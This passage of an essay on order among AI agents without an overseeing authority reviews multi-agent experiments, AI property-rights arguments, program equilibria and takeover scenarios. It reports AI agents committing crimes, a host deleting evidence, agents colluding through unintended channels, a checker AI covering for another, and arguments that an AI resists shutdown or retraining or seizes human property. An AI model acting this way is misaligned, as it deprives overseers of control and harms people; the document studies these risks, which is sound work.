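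Ye and Steinhardt compared this with four other schemes. Checking every report with a small AI model helped, but it cost a lot and left liars free to try again. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well in some settings, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents make mistakes too.

The most reliable scheme kept a record of how often each agent's reports had turned out to be true. In a simple version, an agent with v true and f false reports has a reliability of

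(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a reliability of 2/3. An agent with ten true and ten false reports still has 0.52, so it can keep lying half the time and retain most of its influence. The improved version makes each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, ten false reports count as 165, and the same agent's reliability falls to 12/178, or about 0.07. The platform investigates an agent only when the reliability of its accusers adds up to 2/3, so it would take reports from ten agents this unreliable to trigger a check. This scheme came first or second in 11 of 12 settings.

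This resembles the reputation labels in Kandori's model. The big difference is that the platform keeps the labels, judges the reports and removes the guilty, and no agent can resist it.

### What if the host cheats?

Agents that rely on a platform to judge them have nobody to protect them from the judge, a problem Hobbes's critics would recognise. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town. The host checked every action, kept the only record and decided every complaint, and when it was honest there were no crimes.

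The researchers then programmed the host to favour its own agents. In five runs, the host let them commit 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and deleted the evidence. It dismissed all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 false reports it had arranged against innocent agents. The victims did nothing effective about it. They complained more on the second day than on the first, although every complaint had failed, and no agent ever proposed removing a member of the host's organisation.

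The alternative arrangement had no host. Each organisation kept its own copy of the record, and an action went ahead only if the other two organisations accepted it as valid. A report also needed confirmation from organisations other than the accused's own. In five more runs, the same organisation tried the same tricks, and all of them failed.

The researchers say this result follows largely from the design, since an action that needs the others' approval can't happen without it. They did not test some of the design's weak points. Two organisations acting together could apparently convict an innocent agent belonging to the third, much as Riina turned the Sicilian commission against his rivals. One organisation could refuse to approve a competitor's legal actions. The agents had no way to attack the record itself. Two of the researchers designed the record system and all three designed the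 rules for checking it, but they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

The shared record also depended on the simulation, which none of the organisations controlled, to enforce their decisions. When two of them rejected an attack, the simulation did not carry it out. Icelandic judges could unanimously declare a man an outlaw, but their ruling did not physically prevent him from attacking someone.

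### Submitting to one ruler

An early experiment appeared to confirm Hobbes completely. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents land and a little food and told them to survive. Each agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. Every day an agent could farm, trade, rob someone or give something away. An agent facing a robber could fight or submit, hoping the robber would protect it from everyone else.

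At first the agents robbed each other constantly. Then the losers began to submit, and in all four of the basic runs everyone ended up under one ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs, including variations, robbery fell from 39 per cent of actions to 4 per cent once there was a single ruler, while farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent and trade from 13 to 23 per cent. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to come under one ruler, presumably because they forgot how often they had lost.

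The rules of the simulation made this result very likely. Submission was permanent, and when a master submitted to someone else, all his followers went with him, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. If agents kept submitting, they would eventually have one ruler. Followers also could not refuse when their master robbed them, which helps explain why resisted robberies almost vanished.

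In Dai and colleagues' simulation, the program also enforced the original promise to obey, which Hobbes had left without an enforcer. The experiment suggests that agents stop robbing each other once a ruler is in place, but it provides little evidence about whether they would choose to create one, and none about whether the ruler could keep his followers.

### Who held the power, and what the agents had to lose

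The experimenters controlled the computers that all these societies ran on, decided which actions were possible, and could end a run whenever they liked. Even when one Claude agent locked its rivals out of the server, it could not keep the researchers out. In this respect the agents were more like Shasta County's ranchers, who had a sheriff in the background, than like Icelandic chieftains. Developers have had less complete control outside such experiments. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention two incidents in 2026 in which agents undergoing security tests worked together through channels that nobody had meant them to use, and in both cases nothing was done until people noticed.

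Most of the agents also had no lasting interests of their own. A rancher restrains himself partly because he and his children will live beside the same neighbours for decades. An agent in the server test had a four-hour task assigned by someone else. If it lost the tournament, it gave up that assignment rather than land or income, so it lost very little by keeping the peace. For the same reason, penalties may have meant little to Anchor, which kept following its instructions. The town's residents came closest to having something to lose, since they could die, but many died even though they had the means to save themselves. Hobbes assumed that people fear death above almost everything, but it is not clear that these agents feared it at all.

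The experiments show that written rules alone restrain some models but not others, and that agents readily copy cheats and misuse systems for reporting them. Agents can also sometimes make peace without being told how. But the most encouraging figure, the 98 per cent of runs that ended in a truce, comes from copies of one model that could still call on a human to settle the argument. None of these tests put agents with different makers and lasting property of their own into a conflict that no human could stop.

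## Could order hold among AI agents that no authority can overpower?

The AI agents in the experiments all ran on computers that someone else controlled. More capable agents might escape such control, or their owners might give it up, and then perhaps no state or company could overpower them. Nobody has seen such agents, so arguments about them rest on theory and comparisons with people. Order without a sovereign would require several such agents of similar strength, because a single AI that became far more powerful than the rest would itself be a sovereign.

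### One powerful AI or many?

If AIs improve themselves very quickly, a small lead could become an overwhelming one. Suppose one AI is three months ahead of its rivals and they all double in capability every six months. The leader then stays about 1.4 times as capable as each rival, and two or three rivals could probably stop it together. If they all doubled every week, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times as capable, and a coalition of rivals would do little to stop it.

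Training a new model has usually taken months, and getting more chips and electricity takes longer, so weekly doubling looks unlikely. The leader would also have to use its advantage before the others caught up, for instance by breaking into their computers and deleting their models. This weakly favours a world with many powerful AIs. In the essay *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of runaway improvement through software alone at 5 to 10 per cent, though he admits that the data behind such estimates are extremely noisy.

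### Giving AIs a stake in the law

Assadi refers readers to a 2009 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it mattered more for people to share laws with AIs than to share values with them. Someone choosing a country to retire to cares more about whether it will protect his savings than whether its citizens share his values. If AIs had some reason to keep the peace among themselves under a law that also protected human property, people could live on what they owned even when nobody needed their work.

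In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that trade could provide order between people and AIs. They start from the present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals only partly match the company's, the company does better to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist, and people then have more reason to disable it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off leaving each other alone, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

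Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, since it already expects to be switched off. A peace treaty would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might then trade a cancer treatment for computing time. Courts could enforce a bargain this small, and both sides would gain from it. They could also trade again the next day, whereas a war would permanently end the trade.

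A calculation much cruder than theirs shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that an AI is sure to win a war against people, at a cost of C. Let t be what it gains each round from trading with them, and a what it could earn each round from their property after seizing it. If δ is the weight on the future, attacking pays when

(a − t)/(1 − δ) > C.

If trade is worth 4 a round to the AI and people's property is worth 3 a round, the AI never gains by attacking. If the value of trade falls to 2 and δ is 0.99, an attack gains 100 before the cost of the war. A more patient AI is therefore safer for people as long as trading with them is worth more than robbing them, but more dangerous once trade is worth less.

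Trade could remain worthwhile even if AIs became better than people at everything. Salib's example is a tax lawyer who charges clients $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She should still pay someone $300 to do it in an hour, because she can earn $1,000 in the half hour she saves. An AI might likewise hire people to sweep around its computers to free its own capacity for more valuable work.

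In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan raises two doubts about this. The wage might be too low to live on, and explaining the job to a person might take more effort than doing it. Salib accepts that both could happen. He also agrees that if both sides foresaw a date when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war then and have reason to start it now. The proposal therefore works best while the end of useful human labour is distant or uncertain.

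Assadi thinks AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone because each would fear that its own would be taken next. This argument does not depend on human labour. The other 49 American states could easily take everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, but then nobody elsewhere would feel safe enough to invest. His main historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government seized most private property and industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. The country was also in a civil war, so the seizures were not the only cause.

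A company might not want to build an AI that could keep the wages it earned. Assadi replies that companies would build only AIs they expected to share their earnings willingly, which would give the companies a commercial reason to get the AIs' goals right. But a company that could do this could presumably also train its AIs not to harm anyone, and property rights would then seem unnecessary. Assadi answers that the goals of later AIs may drift.

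### Would the conditions for human order still apply?

People have kept order most easily when cheats could not change their identity or hide what they did, and when people expected to deal with one another again. It also helped if people were roughly equal, could survive an attack and had ties to more than one side. AI agents differ from people in all these respects, sometimes to the agents' advantage.

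A merchant who cheated was still the same man if he moved to another port, but an AI agent's owner can delete it, copy it or run it under another name. Partly for this reason, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect agents to attract little trust by default. They suggest giving agents unique identifiers to which reputations could attach. Without an authority to issue these, the agents would have to agree on an issuer and refuse to deal with anyone unregistered. They could also begin with small trades, as entrepreneurs in Vietnam did, so that a cheat gained little by returning under a new name.

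Copies of the same agent are harder to deal with. If a thousand copies share one goal, excluding the one that cheated barely hinders the others in pursuing it. Their partners might have to hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does, as feuding families held a man's cousins responsible for his acts. This could work better than it did among people, since copies may be able to predict and restrain each other, but one faulty copy could then draw all thousand into a quarrel.

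Software may be easier to observe than people. Hammond and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would let an operator prove which model it ran without revealing private data. But they also expect capable agents to be good at hiding what they do, and an operator might claim to run one agent while running another.

Agents that don't age could expect to deal with each other for a very long time, which should help them cooperate. But they may also act so fast that a cheat gains a great deal before anyone notices. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose that a cheat gets 3 points a round for L rounds before its partner finds out, and 1 a round from then on. Honesty pays when

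2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to **δᴸ ≥ 1/2**. If the partner finds out after one round, δ must be at least 0.5, as before. After ten rounds it must be at least 0.93, and after a thousand, 0.9993. Agents that deal with each other every second would need partners who check on them almost as often.

Rough equality is probably the hardest condition to keep. A declining protector may attack before its rival grows too strong, and AIs could overtake each other much faster than Icelandic chieftains did. Filan argues that if AIs improve faster than people do, people may want to attack while they still can, and the AIs may want to attack first. Hammond and colleagues cite the view that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power helped cause the First World War, and that a believable Russian promise not to expand might have prevented it.

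An agent that keeps copies of itself in many places is hard to eliminate. A surviving copy could identify the attacker and retaliate, which would restore the ordinary penalty for cheating. But a stored copy can do nothing without computers and electricity. An attacker that captured those would take the victim's income and most of its means of retaliating.

AI agents could also be tempted to seize each other's computers. Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, says the winner could run more copies of itself on them, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, so a losing AI could destroy its own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan thinks owners would protect computers better as they became more valuable, but neither can say which effect would be larger.

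Gluckman thought that people with relatives on both sides helped to end feuds. Among AIs, the nearest equivalent may be organisations that include people and several kinds of AI. Assadi expects these to develop if AIs improve gradually, and thinks they would make a war between all AIs and all people less likely. Denying AIs any rights would make such a war more likely, because it would give them a common grievance. Large families of copies could also be dangerous, because they might take sides together, like African lineages whose members must fight for distant relatives.

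### Settlements too far apart to punish each other

AIs might eventually settle other stars, where distance would protect them from each other but also make cheating almost impossible to punish. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, gives the example of two traders in different galaxies. Each promises to use some of its computers for what the other wants. If one cheats, the other may not find out for two million years, and will have kept its side of the bargain all that time. By the formula above, with one round a year, a trader would stay honest only if it discounted next year's payoff by no more than about one part in three million compared with this year's.

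Settlements that nobody could conquer might still harm everyone else. Forethought worries that they would waste resources racing to claim new stars or cause enormous suffering. It also worries that they would set off a physical process that destroys the universe, if physics allows one, and punishing that afterwards would be pointless.

Its solution is to put a superintelligent guard, or nightwatchman, on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. The guard would always be stronger than anyone in its settlement and would stop people there from breaking a short list of universal rules. No new spacecraft could leave without a copy of the guard. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves, and could ask the guards at both ends to enforce a contract between settlements at different stars.

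This plan puts a sovereign in every settlement, so it abandons order without a sovereign. It also has to start while some authority can still stop spacecraft that don't carry a guard. Forethought accepts that a bad set of rules could last for ever, and that a fault shared by all the guards would endanger every settlement at once. Building different kinds of guard would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules.

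### Programs that read each other

AI agents may be able to do something that people never could, which is to let others read the instructions they will follow. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player hands in a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Both hand in this one:

```
If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
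Otherwise, cheat.
```

The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2 points. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program cheats, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the players will never meet again.

Hobbes thought that whoever kept their side of an agreement first had no assurance that the other would follow. Here neither has to go first, because each program checks the other before it acts. The same idea could in principle prevent wars that begin out of fear, if two agents could each verify that the other would attack only if attacked.

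*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself back to work from 1984. Its weakness is that it cheats any program that differs from it, even by a single space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. They never cooperate with a program that would cheat them, and they can cooperate with programs written quite differently.

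Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a program of this type will cooperate with its own copy if it can search through long enough proofs. This holds even though the task seems circular, since each program must first prove what the other will do.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler method. A program cooperates without simulating the other program with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates if that program does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 steps on average one of them cooperates without simulating, and all the earlier ones then cooperate too. A program that always cheats can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but it earns only 1.1 points on average,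 compared with 2 for cooperating. With three players the method can break down, because each simulation may start two more.

Agents that can read each other's code may still reach a bad result. Duclaux and colleagues note that two programs that always cheat are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit it to. This matches the folk theorem but does not require repeated play. The possible outcomes include the arrangement in the first section, in which one side cheats two-fifths of the time and the other tolerates it.

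Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models could use code in this way. The best model read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and judged correctly, in about 88 per cent of cases, whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. They also had agents write programs for ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous program each time, and then calculated which types of agent would spread. Cooperative and deceptive agents could both persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents told only to maximise their own score took over in a harder game about collecting coins.

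All of this assumes that an agent actually runs the program it shows to others. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs both programs, and agents without an authority would have to find a substitute for it. Assadi doubts that advanced AIs would learn much from reading each other, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Agents could instead jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in it. A treaty bot strong enough to control its makers would also be a new sovereign.

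Agents that can trust each other may still be a danger to people. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. People often want one AI to check another's work, and a checker that cooperates more with the AI it is checking is more likely to cover up what it finds.

### Promises that also work as threats

Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent able to make believable promises can also make believable threats. Suppose an agent threatens to destroy 10 points' worth of a victim's property unless the victim pays 5, and carrying out the threat would cost the agent 3. A victim who refuses can expect the agent to back down, because attacking would lose it 3 and gain it nothing. But if the agent can show that its program will automatically attack a victim who refuses, the victim does better to pay.

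The victim could protect itself by showing first that its own program never pays. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does, and Hammond and colleagues call the resulting rush a commitment race. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, the attack goes ahead, and the victim loses 10 while the attacker loses 3.

Automatic threats are also hard to cancel after a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to ensure that its nuclear missiles would launch even if its leaders were dead. Making such a threat harder to interfere with strengthens deterrence but also makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

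Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting where agents may make binding commitments and keeping people involved in the most dangerous decisions. Both measures need someone to enforce them. Reputation may work better without an enforcer, because an agent that wants to be known for carrying out threats has to bear the losses from carrying some out and escape punishment afterwards. But some agents could do both, as the Sicilian mafia could.

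### Would strong agents protect people?

People might be the weakest party in such a world. In Iceland, a poor farmer could transfer his claim to a chieftain who gained by enforcing it. An AI might pursue a person's claim against a rival AI for the same reason, and would probably keep most of the proceeds. But the law can leave people unprotected if its enforcers don't need their help, as happened to vagrants in Iceland and the Gaboye in Somalia.

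AIs could therefore respect each other's property while taking ours, as Filan objects to Assadi. Robbing Alaskans would alarm other Americans because Alaskans are much like them. But if people no longer produced anything, AIs could limit their robbery to those who did no useful work, and every AI with a job would feel safe.

Assadi answers that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete. It will then own property but do no work, like the people it helped to rob, so it should not want a rule that lets the useless be stripped of everything. Assadi considers that AIs might avoid this through constant upgrades, but asks why people could not then be upgraded too. Filan thinks people would be harder to upgrade, because human brains did not evolve for it.

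Even AIs that were sure of staying useful might depend on others that were not. For example, the best AIs might do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones the other 40 per cent. If the best AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might expect to be next and stop working or demand higher pay. Assadi thinks the best AIs could lose more from this than they gained by taking human property. That risk would not deter them if they could replace the weaker AIs with copies of themselves, unless small, cheap models remained better suited to simple tasks.

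Filan also points to how people treat pigs. If setting a bad example were a strong deterrent, people might already have stopped killing animals, for fear that AIs would one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. He adds that animals can't understand a trade or respect anyone's property in return. He compares people instead to a man selling ice cream on a beach, whom Amazon leaves alone although he could never understand how the company works. But the ice-cream seller has police and courts behind him, so the example doesn't show what would happen to him without them.

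History provides some evidence about how strong groups treat weak ones. Assadi notes that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But the American government broke its treaties with the Cherokees in the 1830s and took their land. Assadi argues that this was a mistake, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars with them grew worse. The Cherokee case still counts against his theory, because white Americans went on buying land and investing in it, apparently without fearing that they would be next, since everyone could see which group was losing its property.

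Assadi worries most about the case of Tasmania, where British settlers killed much of the native population in the nineteenth century and removed the survivors. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, and he thinks they had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a separate and far more powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI had already spent years owning property and working alongside people under the same laws.
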